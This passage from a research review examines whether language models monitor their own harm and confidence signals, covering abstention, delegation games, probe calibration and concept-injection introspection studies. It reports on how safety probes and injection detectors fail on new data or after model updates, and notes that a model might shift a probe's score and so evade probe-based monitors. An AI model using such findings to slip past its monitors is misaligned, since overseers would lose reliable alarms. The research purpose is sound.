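Both arguments are sound, but they're about different systems. The switch is evidence that a model with a probe and a switch monitors itself, but not that language models have a capacity for reflection. Counting the switch as part of the system also helps with only one criterion. Neither of SafeSwitch's probers estimates whether the model has judged the request correctly.

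SafeDepth is harder to classify. Li and Harris left the original model's weights unchanged and added a small network, the router, which uses the activation at each layer and token to determine whether to run or skip that layer. To train it, they took unsafe replies, changed the router's outputs one layer or token at a time, generated the reply again, and rewarded changes that made it safe. The rate of harmful replies on the jailbreak prompts fell from 41.7% with FlexiDepth to 30.2%, but the ordinary model, which runs all its layers, was still much safer.

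The router's decisions change the activations that later layers work with, whereas the parts added in SafeSwitch act only at the output. One could reasonably call the router part of the model, especially without knowing how the system was built. But its training rewards routes that lead to safe replies, and a router can learn these routes without estimating whether the model has made a mistake.

Training might also connect a signal to behaviour without adding any parts. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* proposes that models start with a weak internal estimate of whether an answer is right, and that later training connects this estimate to their confidence reports and decisions to delegate. If so, the model itself would be using the estimate, even though developers trained it to, just as a student can check her own work after a teacher trains her to.

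### Declining to answer

The best causal evidence that unmodified models act on their own confidence comes from factual questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, mostly on questions where its confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant facts on Wikipedia did.

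The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence before giving it the option to abstain, so the confidence can't just be a by-product of the decision to abstain. But GPT-4o used its confidence inefficiently. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. With a signal that good, and assuming bell-shaped distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would give an accuracy of about 94%.

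Kumaran and colleagues used steering to test whether a confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B causally affects abstention. They built a confidence direction by contrasting high-margin and low-margin cases among questions the model had answered correctly. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

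The size of this effect is weaker evidence that the model uses confidence than it looks. The margin was the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the direction partly encodes a preference for answering over abstaining. Pushing a model along that direction would change the abstention rate even if the model didn't use confidence. The same problem affects the estimate that confidence mediated about two-thirds of the effect, because the measure of confidence also included the probability of abstaining.

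More persuasive evidence comes from an experiment in which GPT-4o was told to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T varied from 0 to 100. Whether it abstained depended about equally on the threshold and on its confidence, as measured earlier. A fixed habit of avoiding certain questions wouldn't change with the threshold. GPT-4o followed the instruction loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining at 80%.

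This is metacognitive control in Proust's sense, in which an evaluation of one's own performance guides what one does next. Carruthers could still object that a model, like his monkey, needs only a weak belief about the answer, not a belief that its belief is weak. Kumaran and colleagues have a partial response, because they also asked each model to rate its confidence in an answer it had already given. These ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they improved predictions of abstention in all four models tested. That fits a second-order model like the one Daw developed with Fleming, though Kumaran and colleagues say it doesn't establish one. Gemma's activations held no further information about correctness that helped predict abstention.

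### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts the animal experiments more directly. In its Delegate Game, a model first sees which of 50 questions a simulated teammate got right. It then has to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's score. The model never has to state its confidence, so it can't succeed by repeating what people say about being unsure.

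Suppose the model and its teammate each get half the questions right, and their errors are independent. If the model delegates at random, the team also scores 50%. If it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong, the teammate gets half of those right, so the team scores 75%. A team can beat its better member only if the model can at least partly distinguish the questions that suit it from those that don't.

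Ackerman tested 17 models on graduate-level science questions and obscure factual ones, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. A separate baseline test showed which questions each model could answer. The main measure was the correlation between whether a model got a question right on the baseline test and whether it chose to answer that question in the game, controlling for cues an outsider could use, such as the question's topic, length and difficulty for people.

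Many models showed a statistically significant effect, but the largest correlation was about 0.3. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also used the entropy of the baseline answer, which measures uncertainty whether or not the answer was right. These correlations reached almost 0.5. Newer and more capable models tended to do better, and the newest in the experiment date from August 2025, so current ones may well score higher.

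Models had more trouble using this ability to score points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team was the only one to score higher than its better member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Most teams scored substantially lower than their better member would have. Some models, particularly OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Others relied on misleading cues. Several, for example, were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

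This design offers answering and delegating at the same time, so a model may delegate because it has no strong tendency toward any answer, without assessing anything. Hampton identified the same weakness in the dolphin experiment. Ackerman therefore tried a version in which the model chose first and saw the question again only if it had chosen to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained. Surface cues that the controls missed could still explain the effect, as could training that taught a model which kinds of question it is bad at.

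Ackerman didn't examine activations, but *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* reports directions in the model's activations that were associated with uncertainty while it answered factual questions. The same directions predicted its stated confidence and its decisions to delegate, and steering along them changed how often it delegated. Removing them had a weaker and more selective effect, so the model doesn't seem to depend on them alone.

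### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model gets a question from the baseline test and a message that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It must then give a different answer without being shown the earlier one. It can do this reliably only if it can predict what it would have answered.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version, in which the message said that the response had been lost in transmission. The score is

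lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game, its lift is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, which is about the highest any of the models reached.

Models could also raise their scores by guessing at random, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for each of these strategies. A model that guessed at random would score at chance on questions it had originally got wrong, and one that picked implausible options would avoid its original second choice. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini improved on both multiple-choice sets in a way none of these strategies could explain. These three models weren't the best at the Delegate Game, which suggests the games measure separate skills.

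Success may not require a model of oneself. Chatbots are trained on many conversations in which a user rejects an answer, and a network could learn to suppress whichever answer it is currently most likely to give. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of at baseline. Ackerman points out that a system that simulates itself should show the opposite pattern, because its confident answers should be the easiest for it to predict and avoid.

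### A version for harm judgements

An existing experiment, the Delegate Game, could be adapted to test harm signals in this way. The model would either judge whether a request was harmful or pass it to a reviewer whose record it had seen. The model in the earlier example judges 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests and gets 100 of each wrong. It could be paired with a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, independently of the model.

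| Requests the model passes to the reviewer | Correct verdicts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| 200 chosen at random | 800 |
| All 500 harmful requests | 800 |
| The 200 requests it would misjudge | 960 |

The third row shows the result if the model had a perfect harm signal and delegated whenever the signal was high. The team would gain nothing, because the model's errors would be equally common among the requests it kept and those it delegated. The score improves only if the model's decisions to delegate depend on where it is likely to be wrong.

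Unlike trivia questions, safety questions have the complication that a safety-trained model could delegate anything alarming out of habit, because passing a request to someone else may look like the cautious choice. The instructions should make clear that wrong verdicts are penalized equally in either direction and that delegating earns no credit by itself. Researchers should also analyse the model's "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts separately. A model that was merely being cautious would delegate the requests it judged harmful, whether or not it was right, and keep the harmful requests it judged harmless. A model with an error signal would delegate the requests it misjudged in either direction and keep the ones it judged correctly.

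Researchers would need to collect the model's baseline verdicts in a separate run without a reviewer, and use true labels that people had agreed on. The prompts should include harmless requests with frightening words and harmful requests without them. Researchers could control for difficulty by measuring how often other models misjudge each request. If the model still delegated more often on requests it had misjudged in the baseline run, they could look for a direction in its activations that predicts delegation, then test whether steering along that direction or removing it changes how often the model delegates.

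The Second Chance Game would need more adjustment. With only two verdicts, a model that answered at random would change its answer half the time, so a five-point severity scale would be more informative. The requests should also be borderline. If a model is told its first rating was wrong and still won't rate a request for bomb instructions as harmless, it may be following its safety training rather than failing to predict itself.

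## Is the signal calibrated, and whose calibration is it?

A harm probe's score looks like a probability, so researchers can check its calibration by counting how many requests with a given score are harmful. Suppose a probe gives 100 requests in its fitting data a score of 0.9, and 90 of them are harmful, so the score is exactly right for that group. In a new collection, another 100 requests score 0.9, but only 60 are harmful, so the score is 0.30 too high.

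Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average of such gaps. Researchers sort the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed_b − predicted_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of requests in bin b, N is the total number of requests, "observed" is the share of the bin's requests that are harmful, and "predicted" is the bin's average score. If the 100 requests with overstated scores make up a quarter of the new collection, and predicted and observed values match in every other bin, the ECE is 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.075.

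The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the score for a request and y is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it isn't. For the requests that scored 0.9, the average is 0.09 in the fitting data and 0.33 in the new data. Lower is better for both measures.

Calibration and sensitivity can come apart completely. The table compares two invented probes on a collection that is half harmful.

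| Probe | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every request 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives harmful requests 0.4 and harmless ones 0.1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.185 |

The first probe is perfectly calibrated but useless because it doesn't separate the requests. The second separates them perfectly, but its scores are far too low. The second has the better Brier score because that measure depends on separation as well as calibration.

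A low ECE can also hide a serious failure. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines prompt-injection detectors, including the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt-Guard-2. That detector's ECE was only 0.062 on one test set, but its calibration error on the attacks alone was 0.907, because it scored most of them close to 0. Attacks were presumably rare enough in the data that missing them barely affected the overall ECE.

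### Who sets the scale?

The experimenter's fitting procedure sets both the weights w and the constant b of a linear probe. Logistic regression normally chooses b so that the average score on the training data equals the share of harmful requests in that data. This guarantees some agreement between scores and frequencies, whatever the model represents.

A change in the share of harmful requests is enough to break this agreement. Suppose half the training data is harmful and a score of 0.9 is accurate (odds of 9 to 1). If only 5% of requests are harmful in use, and harmful and harmless requests otherwise look the same as before, the odds fall to 9 to 19, so only about 32% of the requests that score 0.9 will be harmful. The model has not changed, and subtracting 2.94 from b would correct every score.

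In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes and more complex classifiers on a dataset called WildGuardMix, and found the complex ones "reasonably well-calibrated" on its test set. On ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, their linear probe flagged 79% of the toxic prompts and 13% of the others, so only 33% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. If half the prompts had been toxic and those two rates had stayed the same, the figure would have been 86%.

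Oldfield and colleagues blame the false alarms mainly on different standards of harm. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for a love story in which the girl dies as harmless, but their complex classifiers flagged it. Different standards probably explain some of the false alarms, but much of the low precision comes from toxic prompts being rare.

Researchers can also fit a new scale after training. In Platt scaling, they use labelled examples to choose two numbers, a and c, and replace each score s with sigmoid(a·s + c). *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that Platt scaling cut the ECE of a confidence signal based on output entropy from 0.629 to 0.025. The model's outputs did not change, so the calibration here comes from the two fitted numbers and the data used to fit them.

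A proponent of self-monitoring could reply that a signal can be reliable even if its raw values are miscalibrated. If a weight and a constant are enough to turn the signal into good probabilities, it must already contain most of the information needed. A later layer of the model could easily apply a weight and a constant, so a stable, well-separated signal could be as useful to the model as it is to the experimenter.

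This is a fair objection to treating a probe's poor calibration as a flaw in the model. But rescaling doesn't always correct the calibration fully. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that ranked correct medical statements above incorrect ones but had a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341, which Platt scaling reduced only to 0.135.

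Scores can also be too close to all-or-nothing for rescaling to work. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two separate models that flag harmful content. Rescaling one model's scores with a single fitted number cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. The other model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1.

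### Safety probes on new data

Shah and colleagues trained 55 probes on the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's attention layers, and the probes' accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on new prompts. Accuracy fell slightly further, from 0.89 to 0.60, for probes on the main activations. The researchers classified each new prompt by the highest of its 55 scores, which should make harmful prompts hard to miss. Yet the probes on the main activations missed many of them, though they usually recognized school maths problems as harmless.

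Accuracy at a single cut-off can't show how serious this is. If the harmful prompts still scored higher than the maths problems, moving the cut-off would fix it, but if the ranking is wrong, rescaling the scores can't correct it.

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) reports separately how well a classifier ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones and how many unsafe prompts it catches. For each layer of a model, the classifier measures how close a prompt's activation is to the average safe and unsafe activations and to its nearest neighbours of each kind, and which side of a linear probe's boundary it falls on. It combines summaries of these measurements into one score. Across nine models and seven safety benchmarks, the average AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.955. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of safe prompts, the classifier caught 75% of unsafe ones. At 1%, which is closer to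 what a public service could tolerate, it caught 41%.

When the classifier was trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, its average AUROC fell to 0.898. On the three hardest benchmarks, the average was 0.821, and the classifier caught only 29% of unsafe prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%.

Some of this loss comes from how researchers fit the probe. On the training benchmarks, optimized linear boundaries separated the two classes more than twice as widely as directions based on class averages. On the three hardest held-out benchmarks, the optimized boundaries kept only 31% of their separation, while the class-average directions kept 92% and separated the classes slightly more widely. The activations were the same in both cases, so a fitted boundary can exaggerate both how clear a signal is on the training benchmarks and how much it weakens on others.

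In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) directly measured the calibration of an internal harm score. They inserted a short trained marker into the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the attention weights that determine how much the last token draws on the marker. A set of decision trees converted these weights into a score between 0 and 1. Like a linear probe, this set of trees is a classifier that an experimenter fits to a model's internals.

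| Test prompts | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 0.985 | 0.045 |
| English round-trip translation | 0.987 | 0.041 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 |
| Chinese translation | 0.802 | 0.247 |
| French translation | 0.778 | 0.232 |
| WildJailbreak, a separate collection | 0.850 | 0.366 |

AUROC is almost the same on the paraphrases and WildJailbreak, but ECE is much higher on WildJailbreak. Platt scaling with examples from the original collection reduced the ECE on that collection to 0.009 and lowered it on five of the altered or new collections, but raised it from 0.041 to 0.171 on the round-trip translations. Luo and colleagues also tried logistic regression on the same attention weights. It ranked the original prompts about as well as the decision trees did, but its average AUROC on the changed prompts was 0.55, compared with 0.75 for the trees.

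The label matters as much as the scale, because a score can estimate one probability well and another badly. When Luo and colleagues put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak prompts, Llama produced harmful replies to 27. The harm score was usually lower for these 27 than for the other 73, and its AUROC for predicting a harmful reply was 0.220, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A classifier they trained on the outcomes, using the same kind of internal features, reached 0.930. Llama's internal features therefore did contain information about what it would do, but higher harm scores did not mean that a harmful reply was more likely.

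*ProbGuard* (2026) instead based the target for its monitor of partly written replies on model behaviour. It sampled 16 continuations of each partial reply and used them to set the risk that the monitor should predict.

Probes for related targets also have trouble with calibration. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic examples and tested them on six datasets from other sources. Average AUROC was about 0.92, but the probes mostly underestimated the stakes. Half the conversations in each test dataset were high-stakes, so a shortage of high-stakes cases in the tests can't be the reason. The researchers wanted to send the most uncertain cases to a larger model,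 and they chose those closest to the median score because they couldn't rely on 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty.

Many systems only compare the score with a cut-off and never treat it as a probability, but the cut-off also depends on the data used to set it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors with cut-offs intended to limit wrong flags to 5% of harmless prompts. When the cut-offs were set on a curated collection of harmless prompts, the rate of wrong flags on real users' prompts exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

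### When the model changes

Developers also update their models, which can shift a probe's scores even if the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear harm probes on one version of a model, set the cut-off to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the next version. In 18 such tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

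In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% on the base version of Mistral 7B to 15.12% on the version trained to follow instructions, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the cut-off, which brought the false-positive rate back to about 1% in all nine tests in the first half of the study. Changes in the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores explained most of the problem.

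This is good evidence that the signal can be stable while its scale drifts. Further training can adjust the model's later layers along with the signal, but a frozen probe doesn't change. The probe can therefore become badly calibrated even if the model still uses the signal correctly. Resetting the probe also doesn't show that the model has a well-calibrated scale of its own. To test that, researchers need an estimate that the model itself produces.

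### Asking the model how sure it is

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received the same request in a separate conversation, with no record of the prediction. An automated classifier labelled the replies, and partial refusals counted as refusals. The study used 300 requests on ten topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request also had two paraphrases.

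Here d′ measures how well a model's predictions distinguish the requests it later refuses from those it answers. It ranged from 2.40 to 3.51. The column for lower confidence is derived from figures in the study, which doesn't report those values itself.

| Model | d′ | Accuracy | Accuracy at confidence 5 | Accuracy at lower confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% | 96.4% | 87% | 0.048 |
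| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% | 98.3% | 80% | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% | 89.8% | 83% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% | 76.3% | 94% | 0.216 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its top confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and those predictions were nearly always right. Gondil suggests using ratings like these to send doubtful requests to a human reviewer. Llama's results show why a high d′ isn't enough for this. Its predictions were right for 98.9% of the requests it consistently refused but only 68.7% of those it consistently answered, because it predicted far too many refusals, and did so with high confidence.

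Performance was much worse near the boundary, on requests that a model refused in some versions and answered in others. Gondil reports that d′ was between 0.5 and 2.1 there, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for clear cases. For GPT-5.2, d′ fell from 1.78 on safe requests to 0.51 on borderline requests it usually answered.

The size of this fall is hard to interpret. With three versions of each request, the model can refuse only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them, so the "safe" group should contain no refusals. Without refusals the hit rate is undefined, and d′ can't be calculated unless someone assumes a value for it. The 1.78 is roughly the d′ that results from GPT-5.2's 3.6% false-alarm rate and an assumed hit rate of 0.5. Having only three versions also explains why almost no requests had refusal rates between 40% and 60%, which Gondil takes as a sign that models are rarely ambivalent.

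Accuracy is a safer guide. Near the boundary, it ranged from 56% to 79%, depending on the model and on which way the requests leaned. Always predicting the model's usual response to each request would score 67%.

The high overall d′ is still a type-1 measure, because the task is to predict refusals. Gondil doesn't report meta-d′, which would show how well the models' confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, but we can estimate this roughly from the table. If we split confidence ratings into 5 and below 5, the type-2 AUROC is about 0.77 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.67 for Sonnet 4, 0.54 for GPT-5.2 and 0.41 for Llama. Llama was right more often when it was less confident, so its problem isn't just a badly chosen scale.

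*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* comes closer to the right measure. It subtracts the share of right answers a model withdraws from the share of wrong answers it withdraws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, 39 percentage points, but ranked ninth for accuracy, while GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth on this measure.

The calibration results also depend on the experimenter's choice of how to convert ratings out of 5 into probabilities. The reported ECEs are consistent with counting a 5 as 100% and a 4 as 80%. If a 5 counted as 90% instead, the ECE would be about 0.01 for GPT-5.2 and about 0.07 for Sonnet 4.5, reversing their order. Llama would still be the worst of the four. Asking models for percentages would avoid this problem.

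The study's most important omission is a comparison with an outside predictor given only the request. Many of the 300 requests are plainly safe or plainly harmful, so anyone familiar with chatbots could guess how a model would respond to them. Models refused 0.3% of the requests at harm level 3 and 57% at level 4. If they also answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5, a rule that predicted refusal only for levels 4 and 5 would be right about 93% of the time. That equals Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, and the rule uses no information about any particular model.

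*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) makes the comparison that is missing here, between a probe and a classifier that uses only the text, though for a different kind of self-prediction. On a model with four billion parameters, the confidence probe had an ECE of only 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.814, while the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.778. The probe's advantage was reliable but small, so an outsider with only the text could predict most of what the probe could.

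## Can models report the state of their own harm signals?

When a model predicts that it will refuse a request, it is predicting its own behaviour. A model that monitors its harm signal might also be able to report the signal's state, just as someone on a ladder can report feeling nervous as well as predict that they will climb down.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by adapting neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience. For example, researchers record a person's brain activity while the person looks at frightening pictures of spiders, turn the activity into a single fear score, and display the score. The person then tries to lower it with any mental strategy, such as imagining a lovely spider.

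### Learning a score from examples

The version for language models has four steps.

1. Ji-An and colleagues took 1,200 sentences from ETHICS, a collection of first-person descriptions of acts that people have labelled as acceptable or wrong.
2. They used half the sentences to find directions in the model's activations. One direction came from a linear probe trained to tell acceptable acts from wrong ones. The others were principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most, whatever the labels.
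3. For each remaining sentence, they averaged the activations over all its tokens and measured how far the average lay along one of these directions. Sentences above the median got the label 1 and the rest got 0.
4. They showed the model a series of labelled sentences, told it that each label was "the score of the activation of your brain", and had it predict the label of a new sentence.

The morality direction is closely related to a harm signal, so predicting this label is almost the same as reporting whether a harm signal is high. The prompt didn't mention morality, so the model had to work out from the examples what the score measured.

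Llama-3.1-8B improved with more examples. It learned fastest and did best on the morality direction, and it predicted the leading principal components better than those that explain less of the variation. But it did much worse than a linear classifier with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their activation space.

They also tested control by telling the model to imitate one of the labels. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores for the two labels divided by the scores' standard deviation. The models could shift their scores by writing their own sentences, which is unsurprising because a sentence's content affects its activations. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effect was much smaller and almost vanished in early layers, but remained in later ones.

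Instructions aimed at one of the first 32 principal components generally moved that component more than they moved the average component, but instructions aimed at the 128th or 512th did not. Ji-An and colleagues infer that the space a model can control has between 32 and 128 dimensions, out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. The estimate is rough because they tested only seven components. They don't estimate how many dimensions a model can report.

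### What the sentences give away

The labels come from activations, which depend on the sentences. A model that notices the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts can therefore label the next sentence by judging whether the act is kind. If the probe's labels matched ordinary moral judgements for 90% of sentences, a model could score 90% this way without monitoring its activations.

Singh and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the human labels before training the morality probe. The resulting probe still defines a direction, and every sentence has a value along it that a model could in principle report if it could read its own activations. But the shuffled labels no longer correspond to anything a reader would notice. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label, in both Llama-3.1-8B and a 70-billion-parameter version.

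Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the principal components from the raw word embeddings of the same sentences. With equal numbers of labelled examples, these classifiers did as well as the model or better. The first component was almost perfectly predictable from the embeddings, even though principal components have no obvious meaning that would make them easy to guess from the text.

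The same check undermined a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to report how strongly they held each of two conflicting beliefs, such as that the capital of France is Paris or that it is Rome. With three possible labels, the models' accuracy was between 0.42 and 0.54. Classifiers given only the embeddings of the two names scored between 0.48 and 0.57 and beat the models in every comparison.

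These results show that accurate reports alone don't establish privileged access. They don't show that models lack such access, and Singh and colleagues say that a better version of the test might still establish it. The experiment with shuffled labels is also open to interpretation. People can know and report that they are afraid even though they can't report the combined firing rate of an arbitrary group of neurons. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models report most directions poorly, so both those who think models have privileged access and those who doubt it could have predicted a failure on an arbitrary direction.

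Testing only sentences where the activation and the human label disagree, such as a kind act that the probe scores as harmful, doesn't settle whether the model is monitoring its activations or just judging the act. If the model uses the same activations to judge the act, it will misjudge these sentences too, and its answers will match the probe's scores without any monitoring.

The control experiments have a similar problem. Singh and colleagues point out that the models may only be controlling what they write, which they are already known to do. Even when someone else supplies the sentence, the activations may shift because the model is preparing to write something of the requested kind. Whatever the explanation, the earlier conversation can change a probe's score for the same sentence, which matters to engineers who use probes as alarms. Ji-An and colleagues name the probing method behind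 SafeSwitch among those a model might evade in this way.

According to Singh and colleagues, the most carefully controlled positive result comes from Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini to choose things like flats and refrigerators for 100 imaginary clients. Each client had random weights for five attributes, and the training examples showed the choices but never the weights. When asked for the weights in a separate conversation, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Without the training, the correlations were close to zero. The models therefore reported something about themselves that wasn't in the prompt, although they may have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences rather than observing a decision as they made it.

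### Concept injection

Changing the activations while leaving the text alone also prevents the text from giving away the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does this with concept injection, which is steering followed by a question. Ben Brubaker compares the method to neurosurgery in *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

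To make a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations of Claude, Anthropic's model, after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The test prompt told Claude that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the activations while Claude processed this prompt. A trial counted as a success only if Claude coherently said yes and then named the right concept.

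Steered models tend to talk about the injected concept anyway, so a model that reports the injection only after mentioning the concept could have detected it by reading its own words. In one failed trial, Claude denied detecting anything, mentioned "my typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed that something was odd.

When the injection used the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified the injected thought about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models mostly did worse. Models trained only to predict text claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none at least as often as they correctly identified a real one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

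Lindsey tested several more mundane explanations. The vectors didn't increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests they don't simply make Claude say yes to everything. To test whether Claude says yes because that lets it talk about bread, Lindsey used a prompt that invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%. Random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Claude noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

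The result depends heavily on telling Claude what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested that Claude had noticed the concept.

Lindsey's definition of introspection requires a metacognitive representation, much like the metarepresentation that Singh and colleagues require, and Lindsey says the experiments don't demonstrate one directly. The indirect argument is that Claude can't answer whether it notices an unexpected thought just by saying "bread". To say that it does, it must first have registered something about its own state. The size detector that Singh and colleagues imagine is a counterexample, because it also gives the right answer before naming anything but has no representation of a thought.

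Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to monitoring in the psychologists' sense. Claude read a sentence and was asked what word came to mind, but Lindsey wrote the reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the activations for the earlier sentence, Claude more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, didn't have this effect.

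So Claude's answer depended on how well the word matched its earlier activations. In most work on harm signals, the researcher compares the signal with the model's verdict, but here the model seems to make a comparison itself. That comparison could still be fairly shallow. When the activations for the sentence contain "bread", the word becomes a more natural reply to it, and Claude may be judging that fit without checking any record of what it intended to say.

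### Something is unusual

In Lindsey's main experiment, Claude's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual rather than the alteration itself. To separate these two possibilities, Singh and colleagues used a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". The prompt tells the model at length that it is obsessed with some concept and must bring it up constantly, but nobody alters its activations.

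When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, several open models reported many of the gaslight prompts as injections. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 11% of the trials that had one and on 49% of the gaslight trials. The gaslight prompt does put the model in an odd state, which the model could report only as an "injected thought", so Singh and colleagues also ran a version with "manipulated prompt" as a third option. The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B answered in one wording of this version, in percent.

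| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Used the gaslight prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Injection clearly made the model more likely to report some kind of manipulation, which it did on 78% of injection trials and 34% of trials where nothing had happened. But the model was poor at saying which kind. When it reported a manipulation, it described an injected thought 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after the gaslight prompt. The model seems to detect in a general way that something is unusual, with at most a slight ability to tell where the disturbance came from.

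How far this applies to Claude is uncertain. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's models because only Anthropic can alter their activations. They also injected concepts at the layer that gave the most accurate detection. In their main experiment, that was layer 2 of 80 for Llama-3.1-70B, whereas the best layer for Claude was about two-thirds of the way through. Adding a vector at layer 2 is similar to changing the words themselves, so a model could easily mistake it for a change in the words.

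Singh and colleagues don't conclude that the models can't introspect, and they accept that the three-way test doesn't test for metarepresentation. A model could learn to recognize the signature of an injection without representing its own states. A model that did represent its states might still be unable to identify what caused them.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that open models could detect that something had happened but couldn't reliably name the injected concept, and often guessed common words instead. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injection also pushes open models towards "yes" on unrelated factual questions, and concludes that these models don't meet its criteria for introspection.

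### A signal behind a denial

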